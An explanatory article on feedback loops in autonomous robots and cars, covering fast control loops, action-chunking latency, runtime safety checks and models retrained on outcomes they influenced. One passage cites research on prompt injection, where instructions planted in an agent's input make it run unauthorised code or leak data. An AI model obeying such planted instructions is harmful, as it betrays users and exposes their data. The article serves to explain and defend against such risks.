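# The sense-decide-act-learn loop in autonomous systems, and what happens when the results of actions return to the model

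## The loop and the terms needed to describe it

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery robot or drone, that pursues a goal in the physical world without a person directing each move. All of these machines run the same cycle. Sensors measure the surroundings, software chooses an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the surroundings again, now changed by the action. According to the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), this feedback between perception and action lets robots work in places where nobody could list every situation in advance.

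Many such systems also have a second, slower cycle, in which their makers record what happened after each action and use the records to change the model that chooses later actions. A mistake in the model can then do harm twice, first by producing a bad action and then because that action affects the data from which the next model learns. Anyone who builds or judges such a system needs to know which of the two cycles a given change runs through.

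### Four steps on a pavement

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a stretch of pavement while a pedestrian comes the other way. Starship and Serve both run fleets of these robots. Space is tight because 94% of the pavements on Starship's maps are between 1 and 3 metres wide, according to Loomets (2023), in *Motion and Path Planning for a Differential Drive Robot*, a master's thesis from a collaboration with the company.

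The loop starts with sensing. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) lists the sensors on a Serve robot: cameras, satellite positioning, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and turning.

The robot then decides what to do. According to Starship's *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022), a robot that meets a person can slow down and steer round them, stop, or reverse out of the way where the pavement is too narrow for both.

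Then the robot acts. Serve's robots brake at roughly 0.5g, which Streeter says is also how quickly pedestrians, bicycles and cars slow down. From a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, a robot stops in about 23 centimetres and 0.3 seconds. The pedestrian may respond by walking straight on if the robot brakes, or by stepping aside if it swerves. The next camera frame shows the result, and the cycle starts again.

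The fourth step, learning, may happen much later and somewhere else. The log of the encounter holds the sensor data, the robot's actions and some sign of how it went, such as whether a remote supervisor had to step in. If engineers train the model on that log, its next version may respond differently to a pedestrian.

### Older names for the loop

Engineers and strategists have described this loop many times. "Sense-plan-act" was the standard approach to robot control until the mid-1980s, and the "see-think-act" of Gammelli and colleagues closely resembles it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised "observe-orient-decide-act", or OODA, in the early 1970s to describe combat. The schemes overlap almost entirely and differ mainly in how they divide the steps between sensing and acting. Sense-plan-act puts interpretation and choice together under planning, while OODA makes interpretation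 a separate step.

"Sense-decide-act-learn" adds a step that changes how the system chooses actions. Boyd's OODA diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, feeds the results of decisions and actions back into observation, and "previous experiences" help to shape orientation. But the diagram does not separate an update to a pilot's knowledge of the enemy's position from an improvement in the pilot's flying. MIT's lecture slides *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004) do separate these two kinds of change. A "performance element" selects actions, a "critic" monitors the results, and a "learning element" uses the critic's feedback to improve the system. The agent also has a performance standard, because the critic needs some measure of success.

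The extra step changes where the data come from. Ordinary machine learning starts from a supplied data set. A robot that learns from experience produces its data by acting, and what it learns changes its next actions. The Autonomous Motion Department of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes learning and behaviour in such a robot as one dynamic process in which each influences the other.

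### Observation, state, policy and parameters

An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. The state is the actual condition of the robot and its surroundings, as far as it affects what happens next. In course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state must be both minimal and complete. No robot has direct access to the state. Starship's robots detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, according to *Robots and road users* (2022), so a fast car 120 metres away is part of the state but missing from the observation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a camera image can show a cup's shape but not its weight or slipperiness. The robot therefore works with an estimate of the state, which it computes from observations and previously stored information.

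A policy is the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. In the notation of *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), it is a function f_θ: S → Δ(A), which assigns a probability to every action in the set A for each state in the set S. With a pedestrian four metres ahead, a policy might assign 0.7 to slowing and steering left, 0.25 to stopping and 0.05 to reversing. A real robot uses its observations, or its estimate of the state, in place of the state itself.

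The small θ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the policy that determine the probabilities it outputs. A large neural network has billions of them, and training sets their values. A frozen model has parameters that do not change while it is in use, but it can still respond to events. For example, the same parameters produce one action when the pavement is clear and another when it is crowded.

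A loop is closed if an action affects the next observation, and open if it does not. For example, when engineers test a new driving policy on a recording of last week's drive, the loop is open because the recorded pedestrian walks on exactly as before, however hard the policy brakes. Control engineers define the terms slightly differently. In a Pearson textbook, control is closed-loop if the controller measures the output it is controlling and uses the measurement, and open-loop if it does not. A replay lacks the path from the action to the world, whereas a controller that doesn't use measurements of its output lacks the path from the world back to the action.

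The second kind of cut is common even in robots with good sensors. Many policies output a short sequence of moves and finish it before reading the sensors again. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a sense of touch to a robot that peeled, wiped and lifted with two arms. With a standard policy of this kind, touch added little to vision alone, because the robot could not change a sequence once it had started. The researchers then added a fast component that corrected individual moves using the latest touch readings, and the robot did better on all three tasks.

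### The fast loop and the learning loop

The fast loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Each cycle takes milliseconds to seconds. Loomets considers 10 to 50 cycles a second reasonable for a pavement robot, which leaves 20 to 100 milliseconds for each plan. In that time, the planner should create 1,000 to 5,000 candidate points along possible paths, at about 20 microseconds each, to look one to five seconds ahead. At walking pace, the robot moves 3 to 15 centimetres per cycle.

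Architectures differ in how they arrange the work, but a real machine rarely has just one fast loop. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for the parts of a four-rotor drone, each of which uses the latest output of the others:

| Part of the drone | Cycles per second | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3D map of the surroundings | 2 | 500 ms |
| Trajectory planner | 10 | 100 ms |
| Object detection in camera frames | 30 | 33 ms |
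| Flight controller | 200 | 5 ms |
| Inertial sensors | up to 1,000 | 1 ms |

The learning loop is the slower cycle in which the recorded results of actions change the model that chooses later actions. Each cycle includes recording, selecting the records, training and testing. Gao and colleagues add that new parameters need validation before release, and that releasing them does not by itself activate the new policy on any robot.

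How long a turn takes depends heavily on the design. A controller that adjusts a few parameters on board can complete one in seconds or minutes, while a company that retrains a shared model for a fleet usually needs days to months. The amount of experience used for training varies at least as much. Among the systems that Gao and colleagues review, RoboCraft, which shapes plasticine, learned from about ten minutes of real interaction, while EgoScale trained on 20,854 hours of human video.

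A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it works eight hours a day and receives a new model once a week, it makes about two million decisions with the same parameters before any correction from training arrives.

Companies have a commercial interest in the slower loop. In its 2025 results announcement, Serve Robotics (2026) quoted its chief executive, Ali Kashani, describing a "flywheel": real-world data improve the AI, better AI makes the fleet more valuable, and the fleet funds the next round. His description matches the intended loop well enough, though it is a pitch to investors rather than a measurement.

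### What can change after an action

After the robot and the pedestrian pass each other, four things in the system may have changed, and people loosely call all of these changes learning.

The estimate of the current situation changes first, within a cycle or two. The pedestrian is now behind the robot and the way ahead is clear, so the next action will be different, although no parameter has changed. An estimate can cover more than positions. RMA, a controller for four-legged robots that Gao and colleagues discuss, uses the last 50 pairs of states and actions, about half a second of walking, to infer what the ground is like and how much the robot is carrying. The part that does this is called the "adaptation module", and the robot's walk does adapt, but the module only updates an estimate and leaves the parameters unchanged.

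Stored memory, or context, lasts longer and can be updated without changing the parameters. The delivery robot might record that a fence blocks the pavement outside a certain building, and take another street tomorrow. Memory can also extend what a system can do. Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, saves pieces of code that have worked and reuses them.

Memory can nevertheless carry an error forward. ReMEmbR, a robot memory that Gao and colleagues describe, stores captions of what the camera has recorded. When asked for a soda machine, the robot drove to a water fountain because a caption had labelled the fountain a "silver machine". A note saying "cup held" causes similar errors if the software writes it when the gripper closes without confirming the grip, since all later planning relies on the note. Memory therefore needs updating. DynaMem, a system that maps a room and the objects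 in it, deletes points from its map when its depth camera finds empty space where they used to be, within a range of 2 metres. In changing surroundings, it successfully fetched and delivered objects in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. However, a moved object stays at its old place on the map until the robot looks there again.

Training compares the policy's output with a target and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the difference. Afterwards the policy may respond differently to the same observation, and because all situations share the parameters, the change can also affect its behavior in situations quite unlike the one that prompted it. An operator can delete a false note from memory, but removing an error from the parameters takes either more training or a return to an older version, because there is no single entry to delete.

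The encounter also adds a record to the training set for the next model, which is easy to overlook because the robot's behaviour doesn't change. What the training set contains depends on what the current policy does. A robot that always stops for pedestrians will supply no examples of steering round them. The training set also depends on careful logging. When a human operator takes over, the robot no longer executes the action that the policy proposed, and Gao and colleagues want logs to keep both actions. Otherwise the next model may learn from the operator's driving as though it were the policy's own.

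Learning, in the sense of parameter change, involves only the parameters and the training set, and the training set has no effect until somebody trains on it. To find out which kind of change has occurred, an engineer can restart the robot, which wipes the estimate, and then clear its stored memory. If the robot still behaves differently from last month in the same situation, and nobody has altered the hardware or the rest of the software, the parameters have changed.

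### Three kinds of learning

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that come with the right answer. For example, people mark the pedestrians in thousands of street images, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its marks agree with theirs.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour of a proficient agent, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls the expert. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of states and actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a search for the parameters that minimise the average discrepancy between the policy's actions and the expert's. For the delivery robot, the pairs could come from hours of people steering it by remote control.

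In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a reward, a number that scores what happened, instead of being given the correct action. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], the expected total of the rewards r over a run, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the robot earns a point for each metre of progress and loses a hundred for touching anyone, training will favour whatever behaviour collects the most points, even if no one has demonstrated it.

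Developers often combine these methods, for instance by starting a policy on demonstrations and then refining it with rewards.

### Distribution shift

Whichever training method developers use, a policy may face distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets in use. The shift can come from the environment. A policy trained in Los Angeles, for example, will meet snow and ice in Chicago and frequent afternoon thunderstorms in Miami, two local conditions that Streeter mentions. Even a difference that looks small can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues report that policies trained to handle a cabinet in an exact digital copy of the real scene had 100% success in the simulator but 25% on the real cabinet. Training on a variety of similar simulated scenes raised real success to 90%. A policy's own actions can also cause the shift, which Gao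 and colleagues call policy-induced distribution shift. For example, a robot trained on careful human driving might drift ten centimetres towards the kerb. It now has a view of the pavement that the human drivers never produced, so its training offers little guidance for the next action, which may take it further off course. This is why a policy can match an expert's recorded actions closely and still do badly in a closed loop.

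## Building the fast loop in robots and cars

The world keeps changing while a robot works out what to do, so the longer its software spends interpreting the scene and planning, the older the information behind each action. Robot builders at first put most of their effort into planning. In the 1980s some tried to build robots that did almost no planning, and by the late 1990s combining the two approaches had become common. Designers of self-driving cars and large robot models face the same trade-off today.

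### Sense-plan-act and the central world model

A sense-plan-act robot first turns its sensor data into a world model, a single description of the surroundings that the rest of the software shares. A planner searches this model for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and an execution program carries them out.

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI developed from 1966 to 1972, worked this way. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes several levels of software above the vehicle. The lowest held simple commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the next combined them into skills such as PUSH and GO TO, with some error correction. A planner called STRIPS arranged the skills into a sequence to complete a task. At the top, a program called PLANEX started each skill and monitored the result.

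With a central model, Shakey could work out the order of its moves before making any of them. Because an inaccurate model would lead to bad plans, SRI's engineers simplified the rooms to make the model easier to keep accurate. They painted the blocks a uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles with no detectable markings, and lit the rooms so evenly that there were almost no shadows.

Hans Moravec's *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) describes the Stanford cart, a robot with a television camera. Its program needed 10 to 15 minutes to take and process the pictures for each short move, so the cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. Outdoors, shadows shifted by up to half a metre between moves, and the program often used their sharp edges as landmarks. The program also misjudged how far the cart had travelled and then entered the same obstacles in its world model twice,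 in different places, until they appeared to block a clear path. Moravec restarted the program to clear the model, and the cart ran into a cardboard obstacle four metres ahead.

Two long indoor runs had gone almost perfectly. When Moravec later fed the outdoor pictures back through the program, a small correction removed nearly all the position errors. But this was an open-loop test, because the laboratory had moved and there was no room to run the cart.

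Faster computers shorten the wait for a plan but don't remove the underlying problem. Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the world may change before the plan is ready, and that if one step turns out differently than expected, the robot may carry out the remaining steps in a situation they were not meant for. Engineers called the result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

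### Brooks's layered behaviours

In a sense-plan-act robot, every part from sensing to motor control has to exist before the robot can do anything. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed building the robot in layers instead, each a complete behaviour that connects sensors to motors. Engineers debug the lowest layer first, then leave it unchanged and add the next. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

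Brooks tested the idea on a robot with twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance from the echo of a sound pulse. To avoid contact, the lowest layer treated every detected object as if it pushed the robot away with a force that fell with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one at two metres. The robot moved away if the combined force was large enough, and a separate module stopped it when something was straight ahead.

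The second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds. It combined the heading with the forces from the lowest layer, and the result replaced the lowest layer's command on its way to the motors. The third layer picked a distant spot that looked reachable and steered towards it. Its steering commands suppressed the random headings but left the avoidance in place.

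Because the layers run at the same time, a slow one does not hold up the others. The robot can move out of a person's way while the third layer is still choosing a destination. Brooks reports that two people could herd the robot through a doorway and that it ran for a few hours without a collision, although the people in its path took care to move slowly.

The design had more trouble when a robot needed memory or a plan. A faulty sonar reading sometimes led the third layer to choose a destination behind a wall. The robot's attraction to the destination and repulsion from the wall then cancelled out, and it stood still until another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new destination. Smooth walls can also reflect the sonar's sound away from the robot, so that no echo returns. Gat explains that a robot with no memory of the wall then behaves as though the wall had vanished,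 and may hit it.

The layers also proved hard to keep independent. Gat quotes the robot builder Ralph Hartley, who found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones. Even a small change at the bottom could therefore require redesigning the whole controller. In some situations, the lower layer should have overridden the higher one. Herbert, the most capable subsumption robot, searched offices for drink cans, but Gat knew of no record of it ever completing the whole task flawlessly.

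### Slow planning above fast reactions

Around 1990, at least three groups, including Gat's, arrived at much the same compromise. They kept fast reactions at the bottom and slow planning at the top, and put a layer in between to choose which reaction to use.

Gat sorts the layers by the kind of memory they need. The controller at the bottom keeps almost none and finishes each cycle within a short, fixed time. It should detect its own failures so that the other layers can respond, and any memory it does need should expire after a set time, to limit how long an error can do harm. The sequencer in the middle records what the robot has done and switches between behaviours such as following a wall or passing through a door. The deliberator at the top makes predictions and plans, and may take so long that the robot changes behaviour several times before a plan is ready.

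Gat's robot Alfred used this design at a contest in 1993. In one event, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze, with a map but no information about its starting point. The controller slowed the robot at the first sign of an obstacle and let it speed up only after a run of clear readings, so a few missing echoes made little difference. The sequencer followed walls and recorded the turns. The deliberator compared that record with the map until only one location fitted, then planned a route.

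Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, using contest code that one person wrote in three days. A person had to tell it when the coffeepot was near, because it had no sensor to detect one. The result shows that a hybrid can do a lot with simple parts, though a single contest is not a controlled comparison.

Dividing the work into layers can also cause problems. Under Gat's rules, backing off after a collision belonged in the sequencer, but it went into the controller because the motors were straining against the obstacle and the robot had to respond immediately. Gat also concedes that the architecture largely ignores sensor processing and learning, which are central to a modern self-driving car.

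### One cycle of a self-driving car

Roboticlab.eu's *Typical Autonomous System Software Architecture* still treats sense-plan-act as the foundation of most autonomous systems. The main difference from Moravec's cart is that a car replaces its plan many times a second. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a pedestrian walking to the edge of the road.

The cycle begins with sensor fusion, which combines readings from different sensors into one picture. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the sensors complement each other. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape precisely, cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The readings may not arrive together. If a camera frame is 50 ms older than a lidar reading, the car may have moved a metre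 between the two, and the software must correct for that movement before matching them.

Tracking then links each detection to an object from earlier cycles. A simple tracker predicts where the object should be now and moves that estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. Suppose the pedestrian was 3.00 metres from the car's lane and approaching it at 1.5 m/s. After 100 ms, the tracker predicts a distance of 2.85 metres. If the sensors measure 2.75 metres and the measurement has a weight of one half, the new estimate is 2.80 metres. A lower weight filters out more sensor noise, but the tracker responds more slowly when the pedestrian starts to run.

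Prediction assigns probabilities to what each road user may do next. For example, it might give a 0.8 chance that the pedestrian stops at the kerb and 0.2 that they step into the road. The planner generates possible trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point, and scores each one against these predictions. If keeping the current speed has no penalty when the pedestrian stops and a penalty of 1,000 points when they step out, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 points. Slowing down might have a penalty of 5 points either way, so the car slows down.

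Actuation turns the trajectory into steering and braking commands. The controller runs faster than the planner and corrects small errors without waiting for a new plan, for example when the car slows too little going downhill.

Every stage takes time. The table gives round figures for an imaginary car:

| Stage | Updates per second | Delay added | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing and transferring sensor data | 10 to 30 | 50 ms | 1.0 m |
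| Fusion and tracking | 10 | 50 ms | 1.0 m |
| Prediction | 10 | 30 ms | 0.6 m |
| Trajectory choice | 10 | 50 ms | 1.0 m |
| Control and actuation | 100 | 20 ms | 0.4 m |
| Total | | 200 ms | 4.0 m |

A high update rate does not guarantee a short delay. This car's processing stages work on successive frames at the same time, like stations on an assembly line, so it produces a new trajectory every 100 ms even though each response reflects the world as it was 200 ms earlier. If something happens just after a sensor reading, the car can't detect it until the next reading, which adds to the delay.

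### What a delay costs in metres

For a car with speed v, braking deceleration a and loop delay τ, the stopping distance is d = vτ + v²/(2a). At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the braking distance is 400/16 = 25 metres. A delay of 200 ms adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres, for a total of 29 metres.

If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, a car with no delay would stop just in time. The car with the 200 ms delay would still need 4 metres to stop when it reached the pedestrian, and would hit them at √(2 × 8 × 4) = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

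Delay accounts for a larger share of stopping distance at low speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows only in proportion to speed. The pavement robot described earlier needs about 23 centimetres to brake from walking pace. The same 200 ms delay adds 30 centimetres, which more than doubles its stopping distance.

For safety, the slowest cycle matters more than the average one. Roboticlab.eu lists watchdog timers among the usual safeguards. These timers can trigger a fallback if a component does not report in time.

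### From separate modules to one network

In a modular stack, engineers build the stages separately and define what passes between them, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. After a bad decision, they can check whether the tracker lost a pedestrian or the planner chose badly. But the list leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, and an error in one stage affects every later stage. The number of modules also grows. Waymo says that the industry early on used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale.

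A pure end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving commands. Training can adjust every part of the network towards better driving, so the network is not limited to the categories that engineers chose. But the cause of a mistake is harder to find when there are no intermediate results to inspect.

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, extend this approach to robots that follow written instructions. Developers take a model trained on images and text and train it further to output movements. The resulting model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray". The earlier training supplies general knowledge that robot data alone may lack.

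These models are large and slow. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, needs 46 ms for the first part of its computation alone, while the robot expects a new command every 20 ms. A speed-optimised version of the larger OpenVLA still took 321 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 6.4 metres.

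### What a longer action chunk costs

VLAs usually deal with this mismatch by predicting a chunk, a sequence of future actions, from one observation. The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in the chunk, and the execution horizon s is the number the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. Black and colleagues used π0.5, the successor to π0, with H = 50 and one action every 20 ms, so a chunk covered one second. In the standard setup, the robot carried out 25 actions and then paused while the model computed the next chunk.

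If a cup starts to slide just after the robot begins a chunk, the robot first finishes its 25 actions, which takes 500 ms, and then waits about 90 ms for the model and the network connection. It responds after roughly 590 ms, or after more than a second if it carries out all 50 actions. A car with a 590 ms delay would travel almost 12 metres at 20 m/s before it began to brake.

Engineers can tell how stale a robot's actions have become by comparing each one with the action the policy would choose from the current observation. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) measures reactivity by the agreement between the two.

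Switching chunks more often also has a drawback. Black and colleagues give the example of a robot whose current chunk takes it above an obstacle while the new one takes it below. Either path would work, but switching halfway through causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two may lead the robot into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one. If the computation takes d steps, the robot will complete d more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the algorithm keeps those actions unchanged in the new chunk. It generates the remaining actions from the new observation and guides them towards the old chunk. This guidance weakens over the following actions and drops to zero where the old chunk ends.

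Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with other methods in 480 trials on six two-armed tasks. Robots using it worked as fast with an extra 200 ms of delay as without the delay. Robots that paused between chunks became steadily less productive as the delay grew. When the researchers added delay, averaging successive chunks made the arms oscillate so strongly that the protective stop cut in. Most of the tasks, such as folding shirts and plugging in cables, involve objects that don't move on their own, so the results are better evidence of smooth movement than of quick reactions to a moving object.

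Estimates of the remaining reaction time vary. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, puts it at 50 to 70 ms for π0 with real-time chunking. That is a best case, because the response to an event just after a camera frame can't begin until the next computation starts. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), one pass through the model took about 170 ms. The robot acted in steps of 33 ms, so the delay was at least six steps, or 200 ms, the same as in the car example.

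Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested π0.5 on moving objects, including cubes on a conveyor belt. When robots executed ten actions from each chunk, those that paused between chunks succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that computed the next chunk as they moved succeeded in 60 to 75%. In simulation, chunks about one second long worked best. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan made for the object's earlier position.

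But more frequent replanning did not always help. One version of the policy barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, it received almost the same image, predicted the same slow start and barely moved again. That version did best with 15 actions per chunk, while another did best with five. On the fast belt, the best method succeeded in 2 of 15 trials at 20 actions a second, and in 14 of 15 when Li and colleagues raised the rate to 30. With so few trials and a single base model, the exact settings may not carry over to other robots, but the results show why a policy needs testing together with the software that executes its chunks.

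Predicting more actions than the robot will use can also help. In *When to Switch* (2026), policies that predicted 40 actions and carried out 20 did better than policies that predicted only 20, probably because errors grow towards the end of a chunk.

The execution horizon can also vary with the situation. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) introduces AutoHorizon, which uses the model's attention weights to shorten the horizon while the robot grasps or places an object. Li and colleagues instead cut chunks short when the model was uncertain, but this never beat the best fixed setting. The model could be confident even when the object was about to move away, and measuring its uncertainty took extra time.

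A system can also update inputs that are quick to process more often than slower ones. In *πR²* (2026), the policy receives fresh readings of the robot's own joints at every control step, while the slower processing of images and language continues in the background. Like the hybrids of the 1990s, it reacts to some information without waiting for the slowest part of the system.

### Waymo's onboard design

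Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's cars also pair a fast component with a slow one. The fast component is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time so the car can react quickly. It identifies objects and also outputs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can carry details named categories miss.

A driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that call for general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane is physically clear. A world decoder uses the outputs of both components to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectories.

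The full-size versions of these models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. These smaller models drive the car.

Waymo has adopted much of the end-to-end approach because corrections can pass through the whole model during training. But its model also produces explicit representations of objects and road features, which other software can check while the car is driving.

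Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defends this choice in *10 AI Lessons*. He argues that it is hard to establish how a pure end-to-end system reached a decision, which creates a risk of "black box" failures. Waymo's validation layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and intervenes if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer is a runtime limit, a check outside the learned policy that can block an action. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai adds that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates.

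Waymo makes this argument after driving more than 200 million miles without a human driver. It reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. But these figures cover the whole system, so they do not show how much the validation layer contributes. Axios also notes that the safety standards Waymo promotes would favour a company with its long head start.

The layer's independence may also be limited, because it uses AI itself and the world decoder supplies some of its validation signals. If the sensor fusion encoder misses a pedestrian, a check that relies on the same encoder could miss them too. Anyone assessing such a design should ask which inputs and models the check shares with the driving system.

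### The case for end-to-end driving

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems. Wayve's founder and chief executive, Alex Kendall, responds to the usual objections in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

Kendall accepts that end-to-end networks were hard to interpret five or ten years ago, but says engineers now have good tools for understanding them. He thinks it is naive to expect to trace each decision of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. He also rejects adding hard constraints or a rule-based stack to a learned system. He says such hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity.

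Kendall's main positive argument is that every drive brings something new, so a system has to generalise beyond its training data. Wayve trains one model on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor layouts. Four months after Wayve first drove in Tokyo, journalists were riding there in a Nissan running Wayve's software. Wayve's cars have also learned to edge forward when their view is blocked at a turn, until they can see round the corner.

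The two companies disagree less about safety than this might suggest. Kendall says that more data alone will not eliminate hallucinations, and that the architecture has to be "safe by design" while still learning from data end to end. The companies mainly disagree about whether a separate check on the network's output is worth adding.

Kendall gives no measurements of the harm that hybrids do, and Waymo gives none for the pure end-to-end systems it rejected, so neither has settled the disagreement. A press demonstration can show that a system adapts quickly, but not how often it will fail in rare situations. A fair test would run the same driving model with and without the check, and compare the collisions the check prevents with the unnecessary stops it causes. It would also measure the delay the check adds, since 20 ms at 20 m/s adds 40 centimetres to the stopping distance.

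## Deciding where results may change the system

A robot with a working fast loop can do its job without learning anything. Its builders still have to decide whether the results of its actions may change it, and if so, which part, how quickly and with whose approval.

### From a wrong report to a wrong model

Suppose a program analyzes pictures from a road camera and mistakes a dry road for an icy one. If the program only writes a report, the error stays in the report until somebody acts on it. A reader may notice that the pictures were taken in July and ignore the warning.

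If the program controls a car, the error makes the car slow down for ice that isn't there, and the driver behind has to react. Chatbots and software agents differ in the same way, because agents can use tools such as email or a code interpreter. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an attacker who plants instructions in a chatbot's input may get it to produce misleading text, while the same attack on an agent can run unauthorised code or leak data.

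Some physical actions cause harm that engineers can't undo by correcting the software afterwards. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi in San Francisco whose perception software misclassified a situation. The car should have stayed still, but its planner pulled it over, and it dragged a pedestrian across the street.

If the car also learns from its actions, the error can change its later analysis. The car that slowed down for imaginary ice arrived safely, so its log holds a slow, successful trip on a road labelled icy. If engineers train on that trip as a good example, the next model may be more likely to slow down there. The mistake also affected which evidence the system collected. The car never drove that road at normal speed, so the log can't show what would have happened if it had.

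### When a person closes the loop

This argument relies on a clear difference between giving advice and acting, but the difference disappears if a person follows every recommendation. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from intensive care. A program wrongly classifies a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The patient's record now matches the prediction, and the next model is trained on that record.

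Adam and colleagues simulated this process with about 31,000 patient records, retraining a model each year. Each false alarm had probability p of being recorded as the true outcome. They used p = 1 to represent fully autonomous decisions, but the same value would describe a doctor who always followed the model. The models got worse, but the corrupted records could make them appear stable or even improving.

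A doctor who sometimes rejects the model's alarms helps limit its deterioration. The researchers halved the number of false alarms entering the data in two ways. In one, people rejected half of them at random. In the other, a stricter alarm threshold made the model produce half as many. The model deteriorated less when people rejected alarms, because the stricter threshold removed only borderline errors and left the confident ones in the data. A person in the loop therefore protects the data only by using some independent judgement.

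The CHARTwatch program predicts which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts and found that clinicians disagreed with 34 of them.

With CHARTwatch, even a correct alert can distort the data. If the alert leads to effective treatment, the patient is recorded as not deteriorating, and a model trained on that record learns to rate similar patients as low-risk. Colacci and colleagues estimated that each retraining would change the model's AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up. AUC measures how well a model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

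Successful treatment can also mislead people who only monitor a model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which clinicians treated more of the patients whom a model had flagged. The model's measured accuracy fell substantially, even though its predictions were as good as before. A hospital that interpreted the drop as worse predictions might replace a model that worked.

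A trial that hides the predictions from clinicians is an open-loop test, like replaying a recorded drive. It would miss these effects because the predictions could not influence treatment.

The important factor is therefore how much people rely on an output without checking it. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, similarly says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but should have it if a safety-related activity relies on those outputs unverified.

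### What gated retraining can restore

A gated retraining process restores part of the separation between analysis and action. Results accumulate in a log and do not change the system until engineers have trained a new model, tested it and approved its release. Before training, engineers can inspect the records and exclude some of them.

Adam and colleagues found that the choice of records matters more than the frequency of updates. Frequent retraining did no extra harm when the training set kept all the original data, which the model had not influenced. It did significantly more harm when engineers dropped old data to make room for new. On the intensive care records, the best remedy they tested was to leave out every new case the model had flagged. Finding the individual corrupted records was much harder, and on one set of credit data none of the automatic methods did better than chance.

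A bad model can still pass the gate. If the test data include outcomes the old model influenced, a new model can score well by repeating the old one's mistakes. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) also shows that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, so a test of usefulness alone may not detect them. Logs also lack any evidence that only untried actions would have produced.

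### A braking estimate that confirms itself

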